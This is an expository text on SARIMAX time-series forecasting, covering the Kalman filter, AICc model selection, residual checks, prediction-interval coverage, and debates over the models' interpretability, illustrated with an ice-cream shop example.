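The last term penalises errors that are large relative to their variance, and log v(t) penalises variances that are larger than necessary. Suppose July's forecast was 580 litres and the shop sold 600. With a standard deviation of 20 litres, the last two terms add up to 7.0. With a standard deviation of 10, they add up to 8.6 because the error is large relative to the standard deviation, and with 40 they add up to 7.6. When v(t) is nearly constant, maximising the likelihood is almost the same as minimising the sum of squared one-step errors.

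### The Kalman filter

Calculating e(t) and v(t) is difficult when the model has moving-average terms, because the forecasts depend on shocks that nobody observes. The Kalman filter solves this by keeping a running estimate of the unobserved quantities, called the state, together with the variance of that estimate. It repeats three steps each month:

1. Use the state to calculate the forecast and its variance v(t).
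2. Subtract the forecast from the observed value to get e(t), and add that month's term to the log-likelihood.
3. Correct the state by a share of e(t), and reduce its variance.

Take an MA(1) model with θ₁ = 0.8 and shocks with a standard deviation of 20 litres. Before the first month, the previous shock is unknown, so the forecast variance v(1) is 400 + 0.64 × 400 = 656. If sales are then 30 litres above the forecast, the filter attributes 400/656, or 61%, of the error to the first month's shock and the rest to the previous one. The next forecast is therefore 0.8 × 0.61 × 30 = 14.6 litres above the mean. Because the first month's shock is now partly known, v(2) falls to 500. v(3) is 451, and the variance soon settles near 400.

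If a month's sales are missing, the filter skips the second and third steps. That month adds nothing to the log-likelihood, and v(t) rises back to 656 for the following month, so the following month's error counts for less.

An older and faster method, conditional sum of squares, sets the unknown early shocks to zero and minimises the sum of the squared errors that follow. Wheeler and Ionides (2023), in *Likelihood Based Inference for ARMA Models*, warn that the method is a particular concern when the series is short or has gaps. Some software still uses the method to save time. R's fable package, for example, uses it by default to compare candidate orders if the series has more than 150 observations or a seasonal cycle longer than 12 steps, according to CRAN's *Forecasting Models for Tidy Time Series*.

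In statsmodels, the state also includes the differencing by default, so the filter uses every observation and forecasts the original series. Users can instead difference the data first, but the model then forecasts changes in sales, which a reader could mistake for sales.

The search for the best coefficients can also stop too early, because the likelihood may have several peaks and standard software climbs from a single starting point. Wheeler and Ionides simulated 36,000 series, fitted each with its true orders, and repeated the search from random starting points. The standard search missed the highest peak in at least 20.8% of the series. With 50 observations and three terms of each kind, the figure was 55.1%. Restarting the search is a quick precaution, taking 0.6 seconds per series on average.

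### Why ordinary regression gives misleading standard errors

A forecaster could instead regress sales on temperature by ordinary least squares and ignore the autocorrelation. That minimises the squares of n(t) rather than of the shocks ε(t), and the usual standard error treats 72 months as 72 independent pieces of evidence. If the error and the regressor both follow AR(1) models, with coefficients φ₁ and ρ, the true variance of the estimated β in a long record is about

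(1 + φ₁ρ)/(1 − φ₁ρ)

times the printed one. When both coefficients are 0.8, this ratio is 4.6, so the true standard error is 2.1 times the printed one. A test at the 5% level would then find an effect of an irrelevant variable about 36% of the time. This is a milder version of the spurious regressions that random walks produce.

If the regressor has no autocorrelation, the reported standard error is about right, but the estimate is less precise than the maximum likelihood estimate. With φ₁ = 0.8, its standard error is again 2.1 times as large. *Dynamic regression models* adds that ignoring autocorrelation in the errors also makes information criteria unreliable for choosing between models.

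### The Box–Jenkins cycle

The Box–Jenkins procedure is a cycle because any pattern left in the residuals helps the forecaster choose the next orders to try.

*Seasonal ARIMA models* works through an example with quarterly European retail trade. The series had a trend and a seasonal pattern, so the first candidate was (0,1,1)(0,1,1)4. Its residuals were still autocorrelated at lag 2, which suggested adding non-seasonal moving-average terms. The model with two such terms had an AICc of 74.36, and the one with three had 68.53 (AICc is a score explained below, and lower is better). The residuals of the model with three terms also passed the checks, so the cycle ended with that model.

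Another forecaster might have added autoregressive terms instead. The procedure also takes time, and a business may have more than a thousand products to forecast every month.

### Automatic ARIMA

Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, describe the algorithm that most automatic ARIMA software now follows. For seasonal data it works like this:

1. A seasonal test sets D to 0 or 1. The original version used a form of the Canova–Hansen test, and R's current default is the seasonal-strength rule.
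2. Repeated KPSS tests on the resulting series set d.
3. The program fits four starting models, (2,d,2)(1,D,1), (0,d,0)(0,D,0), (1,d,0)(1,D,0) and (0,d,1)(0,D,1), and keeps the one with the lowest score.
4. It tries up to 17 variations of that model. These change p, q, P or Q by one, change p and q together or P and Q together, or add or remove the constant.
5. Whenever a variation scores lower, it becomes the new current model. The search stops when no variation improves the score.

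The 2008 algorithm scored models by Akaike's information criterion (AIC), while *ARIMA modelling in R* gives the corrected version, AICc, as the current default. The program rejects models that are very close to having a unit root or being non-invertible, and any model whose estimation fails. By default, p and q cannot exceed 5, and P and Q cannot exceed 2.

The search moves in small steps because fitting every model would take too long. Even with p and q limited to 3, and P and Q to 1, Hyndman and Khandakar count 480 possible models. But the search can stop at a model that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. On the retail series, R's automatic search first returned a different model from the one found by hand, and it found the hand-picked model only on a second, more thorough run.

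### AICc and why it cannot choose the differencing

Adding a term to a model never lowers its maximum likelihood, so likelihood alone would always favour the largest model. Information criteria add a penalty for each estimated number. If K is the count of estimated numbers, including the variance of the shocks, and T is the number of observations after differencing, the formulas in *Estimation and order selection* amount to

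AIC = −2 log L + 2K

AICc = AIC + 2K(K + 1)/(T − K − 1)

The extra term in AICc matters most for short series. The shop's (1,0,1)(0,1,1)12 model has five estimated numbers and 60 observations after seasonal differencing. A sixth number lowers the AICc only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1.2. This threshold would be 1.8 with 24 observations and 1.0 with a very long record.

In one example, *Dynamic regression models* regresses growth in US consumption on growth in income. Adding an autoregressive term and two moving-average terms for the error lowered the AIC from 345 to 326, so the fit improved by much more than the AIC's penalty for three extra terms.

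AICc can only compare models with the same differencing, because the likelihood measures the probability of the data and differencing changes the data. Suppose two models of the shop's sales both have shocks with a standard deviation of 20 litres, but only one takes a seasonal difference and so loses the first twelve months. Each month contributes about −4.4 to the log-likelihood, so losing twelve lowers the AIC by about 106, although the forecasts are no more accurate. If the owner recorded sales in hundreds of litres, each month would contribute about +0.2 and losing twelve would raise the AIC by about 5, so the comparison is meaningless because it depends on the units.

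One can define a likelihood for the undifferenced data by assuming that the values before the record began had a very large variance. Hyndman and Khandakar found that choosing d and D with this likelihood tends to produce too many differences, so their algorithm uses tests instead.

Comparing models by AICc also relies on the software finding the highest likelihood for every candidate. When Wheeler and Ionides fitted 16 combinations of p and q to each simulated series, 45.6% of the resulting tables showed a larger model with a lower likelihood than a smaller one nested inside it, which is impossible if both likelihoods are maximised. The median shortfall in log-likelihood in their first simulation was 0.66, which changes the AIC by 1.3, enough to reverse the order of two close candidates.

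### Checking residuals

To check the residuals, the forecaster plots their autocorrelations and looks for any outside the white-noise range, which is about ±0.26 for 60 residuals. A few may fall outside by chance, so a combined test is useful as well. The Ljung–Box test adds up the squared residual autocorrelations r₁, r₂ and so on over the first m lags:

Q = T(T + 2) × [r₁²/(T − 1) + r₂²/(T − 2) + … + r_m²/(T − m)]

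For an adequate model, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to m minus the number of autoregressive and moving-average coefficients. A common choice for m is 10 for non-seasonal data and two full cycles for seasonal data.

*Dynamic regression models* applies the test to a model of daily electricity demand in Victoria, using 14 lags, and gets Q = 9.77 with a p-value of 0.08. But it subtracts nine from the number of lags, because it counts the two regression coefficients and the variance as well as the six autoregressive and moving-average coefficients. Subtracting only those six gives a p-value of 0.28. The notes still report significant autocorrelation in the residuals, which shows why forecasters should check the individual lags as well as the combined test. A histogram of the residuals also shows one large outlier that could distort the prediction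 intervals.

Passing these tests is only weak evidence that the model is right, as Franses's simulations of seasonal series showed.

### Testing on held-out periods

A more demanding check is to forecast data not used to fit the model. The shop owner could fit the model to the first 48 months, forecast the next three, add month 49, refit and forecast again. Continuing to the end of the six years gives 22 forecasts three months ahead. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, traces this method to a 1971 study of business telephone lines and says that the method probably didn't catch on at the time because it required so much computing.

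The held-out errors are usually larger than the residuals, because the coefficients were fitted to the same data that the residuals come from. In an extreme case that Chatfield describes, neural networks fitted to the airline series had one-step errors about twice as large on held-out data as on the data used for fitting. Larger networks fitted the past better but forecast worse.

The owner can also use held-out errors to compare models with different orders of differencing, which AICc cannot do. But 22 overlapping forecasts contain much less information than 22 independent ones, so a small difference between two models may be due to chance. If the owner tries many models and keeps the one with the smallest held-out error, that error will also be too optimistic as a guide to future accuracy.

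### How wide a prediction interval should be

A prediction interval depends on how strongly each future shock will affect the value being forecast. Let ψ_j be the effect of a shock of size 1 after j steps, so ψ₀ = 1. The forecast for h steps ahead sets all future shocks to zero, so its error is

ε(t+h) + ψ₁ε(t+h−1) + … + ψ_(h−1) ε(t+1)

The shocks are uncorrelated and each has variance σ², so the variance of the error is

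σ²(1 + ψ₁² + … + ψ_(h−1)²)

If the shocks are normally distributed, the 95% interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance.

In an AR(1) model, ψ_j is φ₁^j, and the sum becomes

σ²(1 − φ₁^(2h))/(1 − φ₁²)

With σ = 20 litres, the 95% intervals are:

| Months ahead | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ = 0.8 | ±39 | ±56 | ±63 | ±65 |
| φ₁ = 0.95 | ±39 | ±65 | ±85 | ±106 |
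| φ₁ = 1 (random walk) | ±39 | ±68 | ±96 | ±136 |

φ₁ does not affect the width of the interval one month ahead, but the random walk's interval is twice as wide as the first model's a year ahead.

### Why intervals are often too narrow

The formula treats the coefficients, the orders and the future regressors as known. If the software estimates φ₁ as 0.8 from 72 months of data, the standard error is about 0.07, so the true value could plausibly be almost 0.95. If it were 0.95, the printed interval of ±65 litres would contain only about 77% of outcomes a year ahead, even if its centre were right.

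In *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997) measured this effect on simulated seasonal series. They knew the form of the model and estimated only its parameters and starting values. The table shows actual coverage as a percentage of the stated coverage, averaged over 90%, 95% and 99% intervals and over two years of forecasts.

| Length of series | Standard formula | Allowing for uncertain parameters |
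|---|---|---|
| 16 quarters | 68% | 89% |
| 36 quarters | 83% | 91% |
| 72 quarters | 92% | 95% |
| 36 months | 76% | 96% |
| 72 months | 90% | 95% |

To allow for this uncertainty, they drew many plausible sets of parameters, simulated future values from each and took the range that contained the required share of the simulated values. For a six-year monthly record like the shop's, the standard formula's 95% intervals would contain about 85% of outcomes.

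Chatfield thinks uncertainty in the coefficients usually matters less than other problems once a series has more than about 50 observations. The model may have the wrong orders, the shocks may not be normally distributed, the future values of the regressors may be wrong, and the process itself may change. Wrong regressor values alone can make the intervals much too narrow, as the temperature example showed. For well-behaved series, Chatfield recommends 80% or 90% intervals because they depend less on the extreme tails of the distribution.

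More recent simulations show that the intervals are not always too narrow. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, generated 7,200 series from nine known processes and forecast twelve steps ahead. Automatic ARIMA's 80% intervals contained 79.4% of outcomes on average. The intervals from classical methods, including automatic ARIMA, were too narrow with 24 observations but reached or exceeded their stated coverage with 96 or more.

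That average combines coverage that was too high in some cases and too low in others. When the series had a sudden jump in level in the past, the classical intervals contained at least 96.6% of outcomes, because the jump inflated the estimated variance. The simulations also left out uncertain regressors and processes whose rules change after the forecast begins, which are two of Chatfield's main problems. The results suggest that choosing orders and estimating coefficients reduces average coverage only slightly in longer records, but real outcomes can still fall outside the intervals more often than simulated ones.

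### When several sets of orders fit equally well

The lowest AICc may be only slightly below that of other models. Wheeler and Ionides modelled the level of Lake Michigan-Huron from 1860 to 2014. An ARMA(2,1) model had the lowest AIC, −38.4, but a simpler AR(1) model had an AIC of −38.0, and two other models were within 1.1 of the lowest.

The selected model has φ₁ = −0.05, φ₂ = 0.79 and θ₁ = 1.00. Its autoregressive side contains the factor 1 + 0.92B, which nearly cancels the moving-average factor 1 + B and leaves an AR(1) model with a coefficient of about 0.86. A reader who interprets the coefficients separately might miss this and conclude that last year's level has almost no direct effect and that last year's shock carries over in full. The table, calculated from the printed coefficients, compares the effects of a shock that raises the lake by 10 cm.

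| Years after the shock | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMA(2,1) | 9.5 cm | 7.4 cm | 7.1 cm | 5.5 cm |
| AR(1) with φ₁ = 0.86 | 8.6 cm | 7.5 cm | 6.4 cm | 5.6 cm |

The forecasts are therefore close even though φ₁ is −0.05 in one model and 0.86 in the other. The software reports a standard error of 0.024 for θ₁, which makes the term look essential, but a more reliable interval based on the shape of the likelihood includes zero. When Wheeler and Ionides simulated data from the AR(1) model and fitted an ARMA(2,1), many estimates of θ₁ were still near 1.

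Sometimes the standard errors do reveal the problem. In *Estimating the ARMA orders*, the automatic search chose an ARMA(2,2) model for data simulated from an AR(2). Three of its coefficients were between 0.28 and 0.59, with standard errors above 1.

The choice of orders can even depend on the software. R-bloggers' *Down a Rabbit Hole with ARIMA Models* (2025) ran two R packages on the same hourly electricity series. One package selected (2,1,1)(1,0,1)24 and the other selected (0,1,4)(0,0,2)24. Only the first model has a seasonal autoregressive coefficient to interpret.

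Forecasts can differ much more when the candidate models differ in their order of differencing. Chatfield describes a series for which a stationary AR(2) and an ARIMA(1,1,0) both fitted plausibly. The ARIMA(1,1,0) gave much wider prediction intervals, which were more realistic because the series rose sharply near the end of the record.

The choice of model mattered even more for oil prices. Chatfield cites a comparison of ten econometric models that used data up to 1980 to forecast the price in 1990. The forecasts often differed greatly, and none of the intervals contained the actual price. A standard interval assumes that the chosen model is right, so it covers only the uncertainty that remains under that assumption, which was about 20% of the total here. These were not SARIMAX models, and ten years is a long horizon, so that share will often be larger for a monthly sales forecast.

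Averaging the forecasts of several plausible models reduces dependence on any one of them, and Chatfield recommends considering it. But the average has no single set of coefficients, so the owner would no longer have one φ₁ or θ₁ to interpret.

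## In what sense the model is interpretable

The word "interpretable" has several meanings, and SARIMAX fits some of them better than others.

### Definitions of interpretability

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers often call a model interpretable without defining the word. He separated three properties they may have in mind:

- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and coefficients and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time.
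- Decomposability: each input, coefficient and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the procedure that fits the model and can, for example, prove that it finds a single best solution.

Lipton calls these forms of transparency and contrasts them with post-hoc explanations, which come from a separate method applied after fitting.

Later authors use the terms differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three as nested levels, so a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), algorithmic transparency means that the calculation from input to output can be inspected. This definition does not cover how the model is fitted.

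The forecasting formula of a SARIMAX model is fully visible, but the search for its coefficients can stop at a peak of the likelihood that is not the highest, as happened in at least a fifth of Wheeler and Ionides's simulated series. Lipton uses linear models as his example of algorithmic transparency because their fitting has a unique solution. That is true of a pure autoregression fitted by least squares, but not of a model with moving-average terms. A person may therefore be able to run a SARIMAX model by hand without any guarantee that its coefficients are the best ones, so the three levels of transparency, as Lipton defines them, are not nested.

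Lipton also denies that linear models are interpretable by nature, because one with enough inputs can be harder to follow than a small neural network. An ice-cream shop's model with four or five coefficients is easy to keep in mind. The model of calls to a North American bank, with 28 Fourier coefficients and four ARMA coefficients, is much harder to keep in mind, although it still uses only multiplication and addition.

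De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw a different distinction, taken from philosophers of science. A model is structurally opaque if people cannot follow its computations. It is semantically opaque if those computations do not use the concepts that experts on the subject think in. A model can have either problem without the other. Their example is an engineer who monitors a machine for signs of failure and thinks in terms of overheating, accumulated thermal stress and wear. A simple linear system might predict failure from variables that correspond to none of these. The engineer could then check every multiplication and still not know what was wrong with the machine.

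De Felice and colleagues distinguish structural from semantic opacity in neural networks, and the distinction is also useful for SARIMAX. The model has little structural opacity, and its semantic opacity depends on the inputs. The shop owner already thinks about temperature and public holidays. Few owners think about "the shock at lag 12", but "how far last July's sales were from the forecast" means the same thing and is easier to understand.

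### A forecast worked by hand

The numbers in this example are invented. A small ice-cream kiosk uses a (1,0,0)(0,1,1)12 model with temperature as the regressor. The coefficients are β = 2 litres per degree, φ₁ = 0.5 and Θ₁ = −0.6. Multiplying out the model and setting the unknown July shock to zero gives the forecast made at the end of June:

July forecast = last July's sales + β × (change in July temperature) + φ₁ × (change in June sales − β × change in June temperature) + Θ₁ × (last July's shock)

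Each change is from the same month a year earlier. The kiosk sold 200 litres last July, 5 more than the model forecast. This July should be 2 degrees warmer than last July. This June was 1 degree warmer than last June, and sales were 14 litres higher.

| Part of the forecast | Calculation | Litres |
|---|---|---|
| Last July's sales | | 200 |
| Warmer July | 2 × 2 | +4 |
| Carry-over from June | 0.5 × (14 − 2 × 1) | +6 |
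| Correction for last July's shock | −0.6 × 5 | −3 |
| Forecast | | 207 |

The extra degree in June explains 2 of the 14 extra litres. The other 12 have a cause outside the model, and half of them carry over to July. The −3 means the model treats 60% of last July's surprise as a one-off.

The owner can question any of these lines. If the 12 unexplained litres came from a school fair that will not happen again, the owner can drop the 6 litres and plan for 201. If July turns out no warmer than last year, the forecast falls to 203. The owner can also calculate the August forecast by hand. The July forecast is 7 litres above last July, and temperature explains 4 of them, so half of the remaining 3 litres carries over to August.

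However, the contributions depend on the starting point. The table starts from last July's sales, but the owner could instead start from the 195 litres that the model forecast for last July, given that month's actual temperature. The warmer July still adds 4 litres and June still adds 6, but last July's shock now adds 2, because the model keeps 40% of it. The total is again 207 litres. The shock therefore lowers the forecast relative to last July's sales and raises it relative to last July's forecast. Both accounts are correct, so anyone who reports contributions has to state the starting point.

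### The argument for calling it interpretable

The case for SARIMAX has four premises:

1. The model has few coefficients. The kiosk's has three, plus the variance of the shocks.
2. Each coefficient has a stated meaning, such as litres per degree or the share of an unexplained change that carries over to the next month.
3. Every forecast splits exactly into contributions. This follows from a property that Hyndman lists among the basic ideas of ARIMA: its forecasts are linear functions of the observations. (The coefficients themselves depend on the data in a more complicated way, so the split takes them as given.)
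4. Forecasters can test the model's assumptions, for example by checking whether the residuals are white noise.

If these premises are true, a person can see how the model produced a forecast and which part of it to question. The small number of coefficients and the exact split support simulatability, and the stated meanings support decomposability. The premise about testing is true but gives less support than it seems to, because a model with the wrong kind of seasonality often passes the usual residual check, as in Franses's simulations.

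### Objections and replies

The model calculates shocks from the kiosk's sales records. Last July's shock of 5 litres is the difference between sales and a forecast, which itself depended on the shock from the July before, and so on back to the start of the record. The shock's line in the table therefore summarises the whole history, although it looks like a single input. Under the definition in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, decomposability requires every input to be readily interpretable, and it is doubtful that a shock is.

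The forecaster can, however, replace each shock with the sales and forecasts behind it. The 200 and the −3 then become a weighted average of all past Julys, after removing the effects of temperature and the carry-over from June. The weights are 0.4 for the most recent July, 0.24 for the one before, 0.144 for the one before that, and so on. The model therefore starts from a typical July, with more weight on recent years.

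The early history also soon has little effect on the forecasts, unless Θ₁ is close to −1. When Θ₁ is −0.95, 77% of any error in the first July's shock remains after five years, so checking a single forecast means going through most of the record.

A coefficient can also mislead by looking important when another term cancels its effect. The forecaster can instead examine how a shock affects the series over time, which stays the same however the terms cancel. The kiosk's model avoids this problem because its ordinary autoregressive factor and its seasonal moving-average factor share no root.

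The choice of orders also makes the coefficients somewhat arbitrary. φ₁ was −0.05 in one model of Lake Michigan-Huron and 0.86 in the other, although a shock had similar effects in both. The effects of a shock can therefore still explain a forecast, but relying on them means partly giving up the premise that each coefficient has its own meaning.

The most serious misreading is to take β as a causal effect. Lipton gives the example of a model that relates flu risk to vaccination. People at high risk may be more likely to get vaccinated, so the sign of the vaccination coefficient can depend on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. He also describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The prediction was right because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to give them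 less treatment, the prediction would have become wrong.

Defenders of SARIMAX can answer that they only claim to explain the model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) also distinguishes understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works. The +4 in the kiosk's table correctly shows how the model used the temperature forecast, whatever the true effect of temperature is. A readable coefficient can even help reveal a problem, since a doctor who sees that asthma lowers the predicted risk will probably ask why. But explaining the model is a much narrower claim than many users have in mind, because an owner can understand every step of the forecast and still be wrong about what an extra euro of advertising would do.

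### Trend and seasonality are hard to see

Hyndman, who wrote much of the standard software for these models, makes the well-known criticism in his teaching slides that an ARIMA model is "rarely interpretable in terms of visible data structures like trend ...". Other lecturers still use the sentence, in the course slides *ARIMA Models* and in George's *Chapter 9 ARIMA* (2025).

The kiosk example illustrates his point. A chart of its sales would clearly show the growth from year to year and the summer peak, but the model has no coefficient for either. Last July's sales of 200 litres reflect both without separating them. Likewise, the airline model's coefficients of −0.402 and −0.557 determine how quickly the forecasts respond to surprises, but they do not give the growth rate of air travel or its peak month.

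Cycles are even harder to see in the printed coefficients. In George's model of Egypt's yearly exports as a percentage of GDP, the autoregressive coefficients of 1.68 and −0.80 imply a cycle of about 17 years that shrinks to roughly 15% of its size with each repetition. A reader has to calculate the roots of the autoregressive polynomial to find this.

The textbook chapter *ARIMA Models* explains that exponential smoothing models describe trend and seasonality, whereas ARIMA models describe autocorrelations. In *Designing Hidden Temporal Structure in Forecasting*, Zhu presents this difference to business students as a trade-off. A forecast built from a visible trend and seasonal pattern is easier to explain in a meeting, but managers cannot tell from a chart of those parts how long the effect of a stockout or a heatwave will last. They can work this out with an ARIMA model, which is somewhat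 less transparent.

Hyndman's criticism and the argument for interpretability are therefore compatible. The kiosk's owner can learn from the model that half of an unexplained change carries over to the next month, but a chart would be a better way to see how fast the business is growing.

The slides also warn against differences that have no sensible meaning. A change from last month or from the same month last year is easy to understand. With yearly data, a difference at lag 3 gives a model that nobody can sensibly interpret, even if it fits well.

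According to another textbook chapter, *ARIMA Models*, every fully additive exponential smoothing method is equivalent to some ARIMA model. A forecaster can therefore describe those ARIMA models in the more familiar terms of level, trend and seasonal pattern without changing the forecasts. Exponential smoothing with multiplicative seasonality has no ARIMA equivalent. Stationary ARMA models also cannot be described this way, because exponential smoothing always keeps part of each shock in the level.

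### Structural models

Andrew Harvey, James Durbin and Siem Jan Koopman, who developed much of the theory of structural time series models, think forecasters should build trend and seasonality into the model from the start. Durbin (2004), in *Introduction to state space time series analysis*, writes a series as a sum of parts:

observation = trend + seasonal pattern + cycle + effects of regressors + effect of an intervention + noise

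His example is the monthly number of car drivers killed or seriously injured in Great Britain from 1969 to 1984. The series has a slowly changing trend, a winter peak and a sudden drop in early 1983, when a seat-belt law took effect. Each part has its own small equation, and the software estimates them together. A SARIMAX model could also estimate the law's effect with a step regressor, but its printout would not include the trend or the winter peak.

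The simplest structural model has only a level m(t), a lasting disturbance u(t) and temporary noise e(t):

y(t) = m(t) + e(t)

m(t+1) = m(t) + u(t)

Taking one difference removes the level:

(1 − B)y(t) = u(t−1) + e(t) − e(t−1)

Only consecutive changes are then correlated, and their correlation is negative, so the series follows an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with θ₁ between −1 and 0. If the standard deviation is 10 litres for u and 20 litres for e, θ₁ is −0.61 and the ARIMA shocks have a standard deviation of 25.6 litres.

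In a long record, the two versions give the same forecasts but describe changes in sales differently. In the structural version, the usual level of sales shifts by about 10 litres a month, and individual months scatter around it by about 20. In the ARIMA version, there is only one kind of surprise, and 39% of each surprise carries into the level permanently. Many owners would find the structural description more natural, because a new block of flats nearby and a rainy weekend are different kinds of event.

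That description, though, depends on the structural model's assumption that u and e are unrelated. The sales figures cannot confirm this, because the ARIMA(0,1,1) fits them equally well without that assumption. The assumption also rules out a positive θ₁, so the structural model cannot describe a series in which a rise tends to be followed by a further rise.

Durbin strongly prefers structural models and calls the Box–Jenkins approach a "black box". He uses the term in an unusual sense, to mean that the data alone determine the model, without regard to the system that produced them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* defines a black box as a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret. An ordinary SARIMAX model is not a black box in this second sense.

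Durbin also objects that differencing eliminates the trend and the seasonal pattern, which are often what people want to know. Analysts can recover them afterwards, but he finds the procedure artificial. He adds that several quite different Box–Jenkins models may fit the same data equally well, and that the approach has trouble with regressors, calendar effects, missing observations and coefficients that change over time. Software has removed most of these practical difficulties, since SARIMAX programs now use the same Kalman filter as structural models and can handle missing months and regressors. The standard model still does not allow coefficients to change over time.

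In 1993, Harvey and Albert Jaeger similarly argued that facts about business cycles should agree with the statistical properties of the data and be meaningful to the reader, and that structural models often produce such facts better than ARIMA models. statsmodels' *Detrending, Stylized Facts and the Business Cycle* repeats their analysis on US output from 1948 to 2008. The estimated cycle lasts three and a half years, which is much easier to discuss than a pair of autoregressive coefficients.

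The estimates are less certain than the charts of the components suggest. The 95% interval for the cycle's frequency corresponds to a period of about 12 to 18 quarters. Four variances determine how much movement goes to the level, the slope, the cycle and the noise, and three of them are less than two standard errors from zero. The data therefore only partly determine which component a given rise in output belongs to.

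### Bell's comparison

In *Empirical Comparisons of Seasonal ARIMA and ARIMA Component (Structural) Time Series Models*, William Bell (1993) of the US Census Bureau fitted both kinds of model to 40 monthly series with 200 observations each. For each series, all the models had the same regressors for trading days, Easter and unusual values. They also used the same differencing, so their AICs are comparable. Bell tried three structural models, which differ in how they let the seasonal pattern change.

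The ARIMA models had a lower AIC than the structural models in most of the comparisons, and in many of them the gap was more than 8 points. A structural model had the lower AIC in only a few, almost always by less than 8. For two models with the same number of coefficients, a gap of 8 means the data are about 55 times as probable under the model with the lower AIC.

Bell had chosen the ARIMA orders separately for each series, which could have given the ARIMA models an unfair advantage. He therefore repeated the comparison using the airline model for every series. It fitted two of the series badly but still did better than the structural models overall.

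The structural models were also harder to fit. The best estimate of a variance was often exactly zero, which causes numerical problems. The likelihood was nearly flat in some directions, meaning that quite different sets of variances fit about equally well, as seems to be the case with US output. Bell wrote that he therefore found the "oft-claimed advantages of simplicity and interpretability" difficult to accept.

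His test is good evidence about fit, at least for the kind of series that the Census Bureau seasonally adjusts. It did not compare forecasts, and a model that fits better is not necessarily easier to understand, but a clearly labelled trend is of little use if the model describes the series badly. An earlier analysis by Findley, which Bell cites, used a test with weaker assumptions. It was inconclusive for about half of 40 series and generally favoured ARIMA for the rest.

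*Modeling trigonometric seasonal components for monthly economic time series* (Hindrayanto, Aston and colleagues, 2010) responds to the criticism that structural models are too rigid by letting some seasonal cycles change faster than others. This version had a lower AICc than the standard structural model on 55 of 75 Census Bureau series, and a likelihood-ratio test confirmed the improvement on 35.

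They then compared structural models with the airline model, which Aston, Findley and colleagues had made more flexible in a similar way. To do so, they rewrote each model as a moving average with 13 coefficients and measured the distance between the two sets. In all 75 series, the flexible versions were closer to each other than the standard versions were. Shipments of household furniture are typical:

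| Model | Log-likelihood, standard version | Log-likelihood, flexible version |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 196.2 | 201.6 |
| Structural | 196.9 | 201.7 |

For this series, making either model more flexible improved the fit far more than switching between the two approaches. Hindrayanto and colleagues also report that the two approaches often split a series into very similar seasonal and non-seasonal parts. The forecaster can then choose whichever description is easier to explain. These results do not overturn Bell's, because the 75 series were ones for which the airline model was already known to be adequate.

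The named parts of a series may not mean much to the user. De Felice and colleagues criticise some neural networks for splitting forecasts into standard components such as trend and seasonality, which may not be the concepts experts use. The same criticism applies to structural models. The kiosk's owner may think about tourists, regular customers and school holidays, and a line labelled "trend" mixes all of them. A regressor for school holidays would be closer to how the owner thinks, and both kinds of model can include one.

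### Whether explanations help forecast users

Lipton, Durbin, Bell and De Felice and colleagues all make claims about what people can understand, but none of these works tests those claims on people who use forecasts. Such a test is possible. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability by asking people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability by asking how the formula would behave if one variable changed within a given range. It also describes an earlier study that compared people's estimates of a linear model's output with the actual output.

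The kiosk's owner could take a similar test. One question would give the figures for June and last July and ask for the forecast. Another would ask for the forecast if July is 3 degrees warmer instead of 2, which is 209 litres. Good answers would show that the owner understands the model, but not that the owner orders better quantities of ice cream as a result.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) draws on philosophy, cognitive science and the social sciences to argue that "why" questions call for answers that are contrastive, selective and interactive. A contrastive answer explains why one thing happened instead of another, and the kiosk's table does this well by showing why the forecast is 207 litres and not last July's 200. A selective answer might mention only the 6 litres from June, and an interactive one would let the owner ask what happens if the weather stays cool. A printout of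 φ₁, Θ₁ and their standard errors does none of this, so someone still has to write a good explanation from the material SARIMAX provides.

Users' stated preferences may also be a poor guide to what helps them. Lipton points out that if trust means confidence in a model's accuracy, a good forecasting record should be enough, and interpretability adds nothing. People may also feel more comfortable with a model they understand, even if understanding it has no practical use. A survey in which owners preferred explained forecasts could therefore reflect comfort alone. An experiment would be more informative. It could give two groups of owners the same forecasts, show only one group the table of contributions, and compare how much ice cream each group throws away and how often each runs out.

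## Accuracy compared with more flexible methods

The owner might reasonably give up the table of contributions for a less interpretable method that forecast sales much more accurately. How much accuracy the owner loses by using SARIMAX depends mainly on the length of the record and on whether there are related series to learn from. On a single monthly series with a long history, automatic ARIMA is nearly as accurate as the best alternatives.

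### Three kinds of flexible method

Gradient-boosted trees are a general machine-learning method. A decision tree groups past months by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the temperature was above 22 degrees, and forecasts a new month's sales as the average of the group it falls into. Boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The forecaster first turns the series into a table of past sales, calendar features and outside variables. The trees can detect thresholds and interactions that a SARIMAX user would have to specify by hand. LightGBM and CatBoost are two common programs for fitting these trees.

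A neural network trained on many series uses one set of weights for the whole collection, such as all the products of a supermarket chain. It usually has to be retrained for a new collection.

Pre-trained forecasting models are large networks that developers train once on many datasets and users apply to new series without refitting. TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, has about 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion time points, some of them artificial. It cuts the series into blocks of 32 values and returns nine percentiles for each future step, from the 10th to the 90th. Amazon's Chronos-2 is smaller, with 120 million parameters, and also accepts outside variables.

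### Mean absolute scaled error

Most of these comparisons use MASE. For a series with T past observations and a seasonal cycle of s steps, it is

MASE = (average of |y(t) − forecast| over the forecast period) / (average of |y(t) − y(t−s)| over the past data)

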